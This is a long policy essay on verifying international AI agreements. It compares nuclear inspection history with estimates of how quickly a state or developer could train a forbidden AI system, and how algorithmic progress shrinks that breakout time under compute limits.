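In a booklet published in the early 1980s, the IAEA conceded that nobody can deduce its goals from physical or technical axioms, and that policy has to play a part in setting them. Patrick Roberts notes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the agency also lacks the resources to meet the goals at every facility.

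### How much doubt is too much

"Total certainty is unobtainable," according to the preface to a SIPRI book on verification, so somebody has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. The talks on banning nuclear tests show how that decision gets made. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union suspected that the visits would be used for espionage.

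In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections, while the United States suggested 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviets withdrew the offer the next year, complaining that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". Nikita Khrushchev dropped his outright opposition to inspections in a letter to John F. Kennedy in December 1962, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts, and in February 1963 the United States lowered its proposal to seven a year. By April the United States and Britain were offering 30 inspections over seven years, or a little more than four a year, according to a newspaper report of the time, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

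Better seismology may explain some of the fall from 20 to four, but it can't explain all the bargaining. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that both three and seven were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Officials in Kennedy's administration disagreed about the number, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

Politicians could also exploit real technical uncertainty, as Daley notes. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, but estimates of how easily a cheat could do this depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban could stress the assumptions that made cheating look easiest and insist that any remaining risk was unacceptable. Supporters could point to the difficulty of muffling a test and the consequences of getting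 caught.

The two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater but left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspectors, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

A few inspections would probably have been more useful for a test ban than for an AI agreement. A country developing new weapons would usually want a series of tests. If each secret test carried a 20 per cent risk of exposure, the chance of at least one in ten being exposed would be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. A party that needs only one forbidden training run would face the 20 per cent risk just once.

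### What a visit every three months can catch

Suppose a party could build a forbidden AI system in 29 days, and the others would need 14 days to stop it. A warning would have to come within the first 15 days, the response window, to leave them enough time. Suppose also that inspectors make a snapshot check every 91 days and, generously, that they recognise any violation as soon as they arrive.

If the violator picks its starting day without regard to the inspection schedule, the next visit is equally likely to fall on any of the following 91 days. The chance that it falls within the window is 15/91, or about 16 per cent. But a violator that knows the schedule will start just after the inspectors leave and finish about two months before they come back, so the chance of a timely warning is zero.

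This kind of timing has worried nuclear inspectors too. Cochran quotes Marvin Miller, a safeguards expert, on inspectors' monthly visits to enrichment plants, which normally lasted several days. An operator who had understated the plant's capacity could feed in undeclared uranium after the inspectors left.

Unannounced visits prevent a violator from timing its work to avoid inspectors, but the odds of catching it remain low. Suppose visits still average one every 91 days, but one is equally likely on any day, however recent the last. The chance of at least one visit in a 15-day window is 1 − e^(−15/91), or about 15 per cent. This is slightly lower than 16 per cent because random visits sometimes bunch together, but the violator can't reduce it by choosing when to start. Inspectors must be allowed to return as soon as the next morning. If the agreement allows only one surprise visit per quarter,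 the violator knows after that visit that there won't be another until the next quarter.

More frequent visits change the comparison:

| Average gap between visits | Fixed dates, violator starts at random | Fixed dates, violator starts just after a visit | Unannounced visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 days | 16% | 0% | 15% |
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| 14 days | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 7 days | 100% | 100% | 88% |

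When the gap between inspections is shorter than the window for catching a violation in time, fixed dates are better than surprise visits, because at least one inspection will fall within that window. Surprise helps only when inspectors can't come that often.

For comparison, when planning how much material to check, the IAEA in 2001 treated a 90 per cent probability of detection as "high" and 20 per cent as "low". Quarterly visits fall short of even the low figure. To reach 90 per cent, inspectors would have to make unannounced visits every six and a half days on average, and at that rate it would make as much sense to install cameras and power meters that run continuously.

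Continuous monitoring could cut detection time to hours, but it can't widen the window for detection, which is breakout time minus response time. If breakout takes 10 days and the response takes 14, the window is minus four days, and the response would finish four days too late even if an inspector raised the alarm in the first minute. To widen the window, the parties would have to make breakout slower or the response faster.

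Better monitoring equipment could make an agreement harder to reach, because closer monitoring also exposes more sensitive information. Daley points out that records collected to check a compute limit could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a state can mobilise its chips. A government that fears this will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance and gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand still more access.

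### The argument that compliance checks are hollow

Put together, these points support a blunt case against inspecting AI developers at all:

1. A party that decides to break an AI agreement can have the forbidden system within weeks.
2. That time keeps getting shorter, even while everyone complies.
3. Detecting the violation and responding to it takes longer.
4. A warning that comes too late to stop the violation is worthless.

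If all four premises are true, a report that everyone is complying has no strategic value. The first two premises are about technology, and estimates of AI breakout time vary with the chips and models a party already has.

The third is plausible if governments respond to an AI violation the way they respond to a nuclear one. In Heinonen's best case for Iran, it would take two weeks to notice an open violation and another week or two for the Board to act. That would use up 21 to 28 days of a 29-day breakout before anyone had done anything about it.

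AI agreements could allow a quicker response. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be, so that they don't have to start negotiating after a warning. This would help a great deal, but it would be hard to achieve because, according to the IAEA booklet, states are very reluctant to specify in advance what sanctions they would impose for breaking a treaty.

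The nuclear record is more encouraging about detection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three kinds of agreement: bans on acquiring nuclear weapons, American and Soviet (later Russian) limits on them, and test bans. For each kind, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failures, and these systems caught the few known serious attempts at cheating. Earlier systems did worse. The IAEA at first focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which persuaded governments to give inspectors much stronger powers.

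Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying the use of large numbers of AI chips would be no harder than tasks that nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation would include ways to check chips without exposing secrets and a modest early system that governments could expand quickly, since all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

This is a good reason to start early, but the record mostly shows whether inspectors found violations in a field where a secret weapons programme usually takes years. It is much weaker evidence of whether governments could detect and stop something that takes a month. Patrick Roberts finds little evidence that the IAEA has prevented a diversion of nuclear material in time. Baker thinks states must catch defectors quickly as well as reliably.

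### What a late warning still buys

The fourth premise is the weakest. A late warning can't stop the violator from getting the forbidden system, but it can still make the violation a bad idea. The Senate committee complained that Nitze's definition left out deterrence, and argued that the most effective verification stops a party from cheating at all. A government that expects exposure in three months still has to think about sanctions, lost trade and a rival's military build-up, though the penalty has to be larger to deter a violator that gets to keep the gain.

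Iklé's warning about a violator who can absorb the reaction applies here, because a system that gave its owner a decisive military advantage might also protect the owner from sanctions, although a model that is only somewhat better at hacking would not.

Late evidence also establishes who committed the violation. According to the IAEA booklet, the most important sanctions were expected to come from individual states reacting to the agency's finding. Iklé thought the public would have to see the evidence as authoritative and impartial. A record that both sides agreed to collect is more likely to meet that standard than satellite photographs from one government that asks to be trusted.

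The injured party can also use the warning to prepare. It could strengthen its computer networks, or drop its own restraint and catch up. Suppose two parties each have a breakout time of 29 days. One starts cheating, and the other finds out on day 35 and immediately starts building its own system. It finishes on day 64, 35 days after the cheat finished. The cheat's lead equals the detection time, so detecting the cheating a day sooner shortens the lead by a day, even when it is too late to stop the cheat. If inspectors visit every 91 days, a cheat who starts just after a visit gets a lead of about three months. With no inspections, the lead could last until the cheat decides to reveal what it has.

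New START had a version of this protection. The United States kept spare warheads that it could load onto its missiles, and the Senate committee thought this would make cheating less attractive to Russia. But catching up makes sense only if the danger is that a rival gets ahead. If the parties banned a system because nobody knew how to control it, building a second one would add to the danger.

Verification also provides reassurance, which the IAEA booklet calls the chief value of safeguards, with deterrence second. Most inspections find nothing because there is nothing to find, and this is useful to know. According to the U.S. Senate report, inspections under the earlier START treaty helped show that some American estimates of Soviet weapons production had been too high. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded U.S. nuclear forces, told the committee that without a treaty the United States would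 have to guess at Russian forces and could easily build too much or too little. There is a real danger that an AI race could also start because each side wrongly suspects the other, so honest parties need a way to prove that they are honest.

When breakout time is short, a clean inspection is reassuring only briefly. If inspectors have seen every relevant chip and found no violation, nobody can finish the forbidden system within the next 29 days. After that, someone could have finished it despite the clean report. If inspections happen every 91 days, the guarantee covers about a third of the time.

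So the fourth premise is false as stated, but it is harder to dismiss the narrower claim that a late warning is worth little if the system gives its owner a decisive advantage or if nobody can undo the violation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and later admitted the breach and corrected it. A radar can be taken down, but the owner of a forbidden model may have hidden copies of its weights by the time anyone complains. Daley calls the discovery of a forbidden model that has already been trained and copied "information, not a warning".

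### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is probably the closest precedent for an agreement without timely warning. It bans biological weapons but has no standing verification system. Daley notes that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. It may also be in a plant full of commercial secrets. The treaty permits defensive research, which can be hard to tell from offensive work. Countries with a large biotechnology industry therefore have much of what they need to break out. Negotiators tried to add a verification protocol, but the talks failed, partly over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

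The Soviet Union joined the convention and violated it on a huge scale, through a network called Biopreparat that posed as civilian research. When the United States learned of the violation, it could do little except publicise the evidence and prepare for biological attacks in case of war. According to the U.S. Senate report, the publicity damaged Soviet prestige, and Biopreparat was eventually dismantled or moved to acceptable work, though concerns about Russian military laboratories remain. The collapse of the Soviet Union must have had a lot to do with the changes at Biopreparat, so exposure probably doesn't deserve all the credit.

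The convention is therefore poor evidence either that late warnings are worthless or that they are enough. Exposure helped, but it took years. The United States could wait because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and because a biological weapon in storage harms nobody outside the laboratory. But a forbidden AI system could be useful to its owner from the day it is finished, perhaps by speeding up research on the next one.

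## How quickly a party could build a dangerous system in the open

The case against inspecting AI developers starts from the claim that a party could build a forbidden system within weeks of deciding to. In an open breakout, the party uses its declared data centres, so the other side knows roughly which chips it has. The claim is therefore fairly easy to test, provided the test specifies what the party starts with and what it is trying to build.

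### Where an AI breakout starts and ends

The calculation of Iran's breakout time began with a measured stock of uranium and a counted set of centrifuges, and ended at 25 kilograms of U-235. A calculation for AI also needs a defined start and end. The start is the best position an agreement permits, and the end is the capability it forbids. Breakout time is how long a party would take to get from one to the other, starting from the day it decides to.

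A party starts with the most capable model it is allowed to keep, the chips it can use and the methods its researchers know. These correspond roughly to Iran's enriched uranium gas, its centrifuges and their design. If the permitted model is close to the forbidden level, the party has already done most of the work, as Iran had once it had enriched uranium to 60 per cent.

The endpoint of breakout time is harder to define because people who want limits fear different things. Some worry about a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon, others about AI that automates AI research and could then build its own successors. Even "automates AI research" can mean different things. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two rival countries, uses one milestone for AI that automates the engineering work in machine learning and another for AI that surpasses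 human scientists in every field. In Gan's scenario, the two milestones are 18 months apart at full speed. Two governments could therefore both promise not to automate AI research and still disagree by a year and a half about how close they were to doing it.

AI has no agreed counterpart to the IAEA's significant quantity. Training compute is the obvious candidate, but the same number of operations produces a better model each year as methods improve. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records. That total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about what the figure means for treaties. A ceiling of 10^26 operations would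 therefore have allowed most of the year's Claude models.

Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree on limits based partly on it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capability tests, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have treated the weaker model as the more dangerous one. OpenAI and Anthropic also measure loss on different text, so their figures are hard to compare.

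Capability tests measure the danger more directly. But while 25 kilograms of U-235 is much the same thing in any country, the harm a model can do also depends on who is using it and how well everyone else has prepared.

The IAEA's amount is partly a convention too, since experienced states have built warheads with less. Governments could likewise agree on a test score as the threshold, but they would have to revise it as tests went out of date, and each revision would change everyone's breakout time. For a rough calculation, 10^26 operations is a reasonable stand-in, because it was enough for most of a leading developer's models this year.

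### The time for one training run

The time for a training run is

time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve in practice. An H100 that can do 10^15 operations a second does 4 × 10^14 useful ones at 40 per cent utilisation. A hundred thousand of them do 4 × 10^19 a second, so they need 2.5 million seconds for 10^26 operations, or about 29 days.

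| Operations needed | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 3 × 10^26 | 2.4 years | 87 days | 9 days |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | 12 years | 14 months | 43 days |

The two larger totals come from Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models. Nesov used 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for the first version of Claude Fable 5, one of the company's strongest models, and guessed 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger model whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show how much the answer depends on which model a cheating party needs.

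Chips on this scale already exist. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. By the formula, it could do 10^26 operations in two days and 1.5 × 10^27 in 29 days.

The shortest times in the table are underestimates. Training proceeds in steps, and each step must update the model's weights before the next can start. Extra chips let the model process more text in each step, but past a certain point the additional text improves the step very little, and the chips spend more of their time exchanging results. A million chips would probably need more than three days to perform 10^26 operations. But even two weeks would leave other governments very little time.

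A party with 10,000 chips is in a much weaker position because its training run would take 290 days. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months (roughly 270 days) are not worthwhile, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods could still do better.

### Pretraining a new model, or improving an old one

Pretraining runs at the leading companies take far longer than three days. Epoch AI finds that training times for the largest language models have grown by about 40 per cent a year since 2020, and expects them to reach the nine-month limit around 2027. But those companies want the most capable model their chips can produce. A party racing to reach a fixed threshold before anyone could respond would accept a smaller model and use more of its chips to train it, so the industry's training times are weak evidence of how short a run could be.

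The party might not need to pretrain anything. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, according to Radar Digital, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, so most of the improvement presumably came from post-training. Anthropic released the three models over about eight months, from June 2024 to February 2025.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher "relatively efficiently". They acknowledge that nobody knows how far post-training can go without better pretraining. If it can go that far, an agreement that stopped new pretraining runs would leave open the most worrying route, which is post-training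 existing models.

Post-training on the scale of this year's typical Claude model would fit within the same 29 days on 100,000 H100s, since 10^26 operations covers both stages. But extra chips speed up reinforcement learning less than the formula implies. The model has to attempt a task before the attempt can be scored, and long tasks take time however many chips are available. If each attempt takes two hours and the model needs 500 rounds of attempts and corrections, one after another, the training takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, even with unlimited chips. Developers can overlap the rounds to save some of this time, but probably not all of it.

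Fine-tuning a permitted model for one dangerous use would need far less computation. If it took 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the total above, a thousand H100s would finish in about seven hours. A limit on chips would hardly slow such a project, and most of the time would go to preparation and testing.

### Taking chips away from customers

A company that breaks an agreement can quickly switch the chips that serve its customers to training, without any new buildings. The forum essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that a data centre serving weak models to the public looks very similar to one running powerful AI agents inside the company.

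Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, divided about evenly between research and serving customers. By the formula, the research half could do 10^26 operations in 3.4 days. Adding the other half would save only 1.7 days, and it would cut off around a billion users, who would quickly notice.

Anthropic has less compute to move from serving customers to research. In 2025 it spent about $4.1 billion on compute for training and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, according to Epoch AI. In the first half of 2026, serving customers accounted for less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute spending, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If a third of its chips serve customers, moving them all to research would increase research compute by half and cut a 29-day run to about 19 days.

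This route would matter more under an agreement that had already restricted research. In Dean and Larsen's example, a limit cuts the share of compute used for new capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent. A company that reversed the cut would more than triple its research compute without buying more chips.

### Starting from a model anyone can download

Some developers publish the weights of their models, so a party that has never pretrained a large model can download one of these open-weight models and build on it. How far behind the leading developers it starts depends on the gap between the open models and the best closed ones.

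*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score and the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases fell in the same range, with Llama 3.1 405B trailing by 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 by 130.

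Other measures agree fairly well. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the lag at four months since January, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, noticeably more than Kimi's lag. The estimates use different tests and dates, and Raschka cautions that the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

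If governments had frozen the public frontier on 3 December, anyone with enough chips could have started from about where the frontier stood at the beginning of September. Breakout time could differ from this 93-day lag. A skilled team might cover the missing ground faster, since others have shown that it can be done, and a weak team might never cover it. An agreement can't lengthen anyone's breakout time by taking away a model that thousands of people have already copied. If the forbidden capability is at or below the level of the best open model, a party with the chips to run that model has a breakout time of zero.

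### Copying from a stronger model

Distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, can be very quick. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per weight to generate one token (a word or part of a word) and about six per weight to train on one. Suppose a model that uses 500 billion weights for each token generates 10 billion tokens of answers, and a model with 100 billion weights then trains on them. Generating the answers takes 10^22 operations, and the training takes 6 × 10^21. On 10,000 H100s, at 10 per cent utilisation for generation and 40 per cent for training, the whole job takes a little over three hours.

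The harder part of distillation is getting access to the stronger model. A company can limit how many questions a customer may ask and watch for customers who seem to be harvesting answers. Distillation seldom makes a model much better than the one it learns from. It therefore shortens breakout for a party that is behind, by helping it catch up with the best permitted model first, but does little for the leader. Once somebody has built a forbidden model, however, copying its abilities into a smaller and cheaper one could take only days.

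### Experiments, failures and tests

The formula covers one successful run, but developers also use compute for other work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that most research compute goes to experiments at various scales, generating training data, and unreleased models. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI. If the final run were a quarter of the total, a model with a final run of 10^26 operations would require 4 × 10^26 in all, which would take 100,000 H100s 116 days instead of 29.

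Runs also go wrong, and a party that had to abandon its run halfway and start again would finish on day 43. Larger runs are riskier, and developers usually make test runs at intermediate sizes, one after another, before committing to a large one. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, suggest that this may be part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected and required much more human effort.

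A cheat could skip more of this if it is repeating earlier work than if it is discovering something new. A developer that trained a similar model last year already has the data, the code and staff who remember what failed, so it could come close to 29 days. If the forbidden capability is beyond anything that exists, the cheat has to work out how to achieve it, and an inspector can't calculate how long that will take from the number of operations and chips.

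A party can also do the experiments before it breaks the agreement, if small experiments are legal or go unnoticed. A cautious inspector would assume that it had done so, much as the IAEA assumes that a country's bomb workshops are ready. This assumption brings the estimated breakout time back towards the length of the final training run.

After training, the party still has to find out whether the model can do what the party wanted. The nuclear equivalent is the gap between having enough uranium and having a working weapon, which former US officials put at about a year for Iran. For AI, the length of the gap depends on the danger. Someone using a model to help make a biological weapon would still have to obtain materials and do laboratory work, with plenty of chances to fail or get caught. An AI that automates AI research has almost no such gap, because the chips that trained it can run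 thousands of copies that can start work the same day.

The two calculations also time different parts of the work. Analysts of Iran's program timed what was probably the hardest part of building a bomb, while the AI calculation times the final training run, which is the easiest part to time but often not the slowest.

Breakout within weeks is therefore realistic for a party that has about 100,000 or more modern chips and is repeating a known kind of training run, or for one that only has to post-train a strong permitted model. It is not realistic for a party with 10,000 chips that needs a new model of this size, and it is unproven for any party that needs a real discovery. Unfortunately, the United States and China are the parties most likely to sign an agreement and also the most likely to have the chips and experience for a fast breakout.

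### How fast a state could pool its chips

A government could take chips from other owners and add them to those of its leading developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies and other businesses.

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, examined what the United States could build if it pursued AI as it once pursued the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. They assumed spending of about $244 billion a year, the same share of national income as the Apollo programme at its peak. By the end of 2027, such a project could have the equivalent of 27 million H100s and complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. It would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New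 York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought power would not limit the project, because American utilities already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority.

Most of that would come from years of buying chips, which would not help a party during a 29-day breakout. The study's estimate for pooling alone is more relevant. Bringing existing American chips under one organisation would give it four to five times the compute of the largest single project and move the growth of training runs forward by about a year. If the largest project needed 29 days for a run, the pooled chips would need six or seven, assuming they worked together perfectly.

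Pooling a country's chips to train one model would take time. The government would have to issue orders, the owners would have to cut off their customers, and engineers would have to make different kinds of chips in distant buildings work together. Nobody has tried this on a national scale, and organising it could easily take longer than the training. A government that had rehearsed would organise it faster. The government would not need new electricity supplies, because it could leave the chips where they are and spread the training over many sites, with some loss of efficiency.

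Building new data centres is much slower than pooling old ones. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build. According to Finke, the fastest large AI data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt site will take twelve. So only chips that are already installed matter in an open breakout that lasts weeks. A party that had to start by building would have a breakout time of at least several months. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), uses this delay by requiring a state that wants to leave to give twelve months' notice and remove its large chip clusters first.

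### AI that speeds up its own development

Developers may work faster as they get closer to building a dangerous AI system, because an AI system can help build a better one. The last stage of enriching uranium is also quick, but that is because little work remains, not because the enriched uranium helps run the centrifuges.

Gan's model illustrates how large this effect could be. Its capability scale runs from 0 (an AI that automates machine learning engineering) to 1 (an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). With the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at 1 as at 0. A developer at full speed takes 15 months to get from 0 to 0.5 and three months to get from 0.5 to 1. The same equations give about one month for getting from 0.75 to 1.

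Some of that acceleration comes from new chips, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. If the number of chips stayed fixed, the whole process would take longer, but the second half would still take only about a quarter of the total time.

Gan calls the numbers a scenario, not an estimate. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the tenfold speed-up is an assumption. Research could also slow down near the highest levels of capability if the remaining problems were harder, or if progress depended on experiments that even very capable AI could not speed up.

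The evidence so far is that AI already speeds up its own development, by an uncertain amount. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but that doesn't mean they make eight times as much progress. A better guide is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems and had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how firm the estimate is. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining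 loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years, but they didn't measure how much AI contributed.

If Gan's curve is even roughly right, negotiators could badly misjudge how much time a limit gives them. A limit halfway up the scale leaves three months of an 18-month build, rather than the nine they might expect. A limit three quarters of the way up leaves about one month, and a party that had reached it would have a very capable AI researcher to help with the rest.

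## How breakout time shrinks while every party complies

The case against inspecting AI developers depends on the assumption that breakout time keeps getting shorter even while everyone obeys the rules. The length of a training run is the number of operations it needs divided by the number the party's chips can do each day. Better methods reduce the operations needed, and more chips complete them faster. If an agreement allows either, breakout time can fall even while inspectors correctly find no violations.

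### Measuring how much compute better methods save

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by picking a fixed result and working out how much less compute it takes each year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for programs that recognise objects in photographs, using the accuracy of AlexNet, a program from 2012, as the fixed result. By 2019 developers could match that accuracy with a forty-fourth of the compute, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

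Language models are harder to compare over time, because new models soon get nearly everything right on the old tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability. They then described a model's capability C as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. If better methods raise b by Δb, a developer can divide the compute by e^(Δb/k) and still reach the same capability.

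To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared Meta models of different sizes trained with the same data and methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is 5.9, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

That estimate is very uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. One family of Meta's models gives a fourfold fall each year, and another gives a twentyfold fall. The full range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. Scher and Thiergart earlier used about threefold.

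Small training runs give an even lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or a little under twice as efficient each year.

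### What happens to a fixed limit

Suppose an agreement forbids a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today. At a sixfold fall each year, it would take 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. A run that now takes 29 days on 100,000 H100s would take about 19 hours on the same machines. Slower progress changes the dates more than the outcome:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Operations needed after two years | Length of the 29-day run after two years | When the run first takes less than 14 days |
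|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7 days | After about 13 months |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3 days | After 8 months |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 19 hours | After 5 months |

If other governments need 14 days to respond, they can no longer respond in time after the dates in the last column, however quickly someone raises the alarm.

More parties also become able to build the forbidden system. A party with 10,000 H100s would need 290 days for the run today, which is close to hopeless. After two years of sixfold annual progress, it would need eight days.

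Total breakout time shrinks more slowly than the training run, because better methods do much less to shorten the final testing or the rounds of reinforcement learning, which must run one after another. If those steps add a fixed two weeks, breakout time falls from 43 days to 15 over the two years, roughly a threefold drop, while the training run alone shrinks 36-fold.

A ceiling on compute is less effective than a ban on a capability, because developers can reach that capability without breaking the ceiling. At the same sixfold annual rate, a run just under a ceiling of 10^26 operations would in two years produce a model that would take 3.6 × 10^27 operations today. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods raise capability by about 0.3 points a year even when compute stays the same. The most capable models had been gaining about 0.55 points a year in total, roughly the distance from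 GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. On these figures, if compute were frozen but research continued, capability would still grow at more than half its previous rate.

The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the ceiling. Scher and Thiergart argue that, as methods improve, verifiers have to monitor a growing share of the world's compute or else monitor a large share from the start. Anthropic has already moved toward a lower threshold in domestic regulation. It called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, but since June it has recommended 10^25. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said this month that a threshold of 10^26 could miss some quite capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At a sixfold improvement each year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress, so negotiators would soon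 have to lower the ceiling again.

### Whether progress is speeding up

Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, but also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and argued that developers should track it together. Loss is a logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after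 that. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity went from falling about 2 per cent a year to about 14 per cent.

Pretraining had barely improved until this year. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but had similar losses, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from post-training. Pretraining began to improve with GPT-5.3. Anthropic may be seeing a similar improvement. Its newest unreleased model, from November, has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

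Loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when its methods improve, and the published figures don't separate the two, so the sevenfold change doesn't establish that drift is seven times faster. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, offers a more mundane explanation that fits the dates well. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this explanation is right, the steep stretch mostly reflects delayed gains arriving together, and the curve should flatten.

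The evaluation group METR noted on 5 December that OpenAI's loss data break from the earlier trend, while two broad indices of capability do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively explains the gap by differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers. Breakout time depends on capability, so the indices are probably a better guide to it than the loss data.

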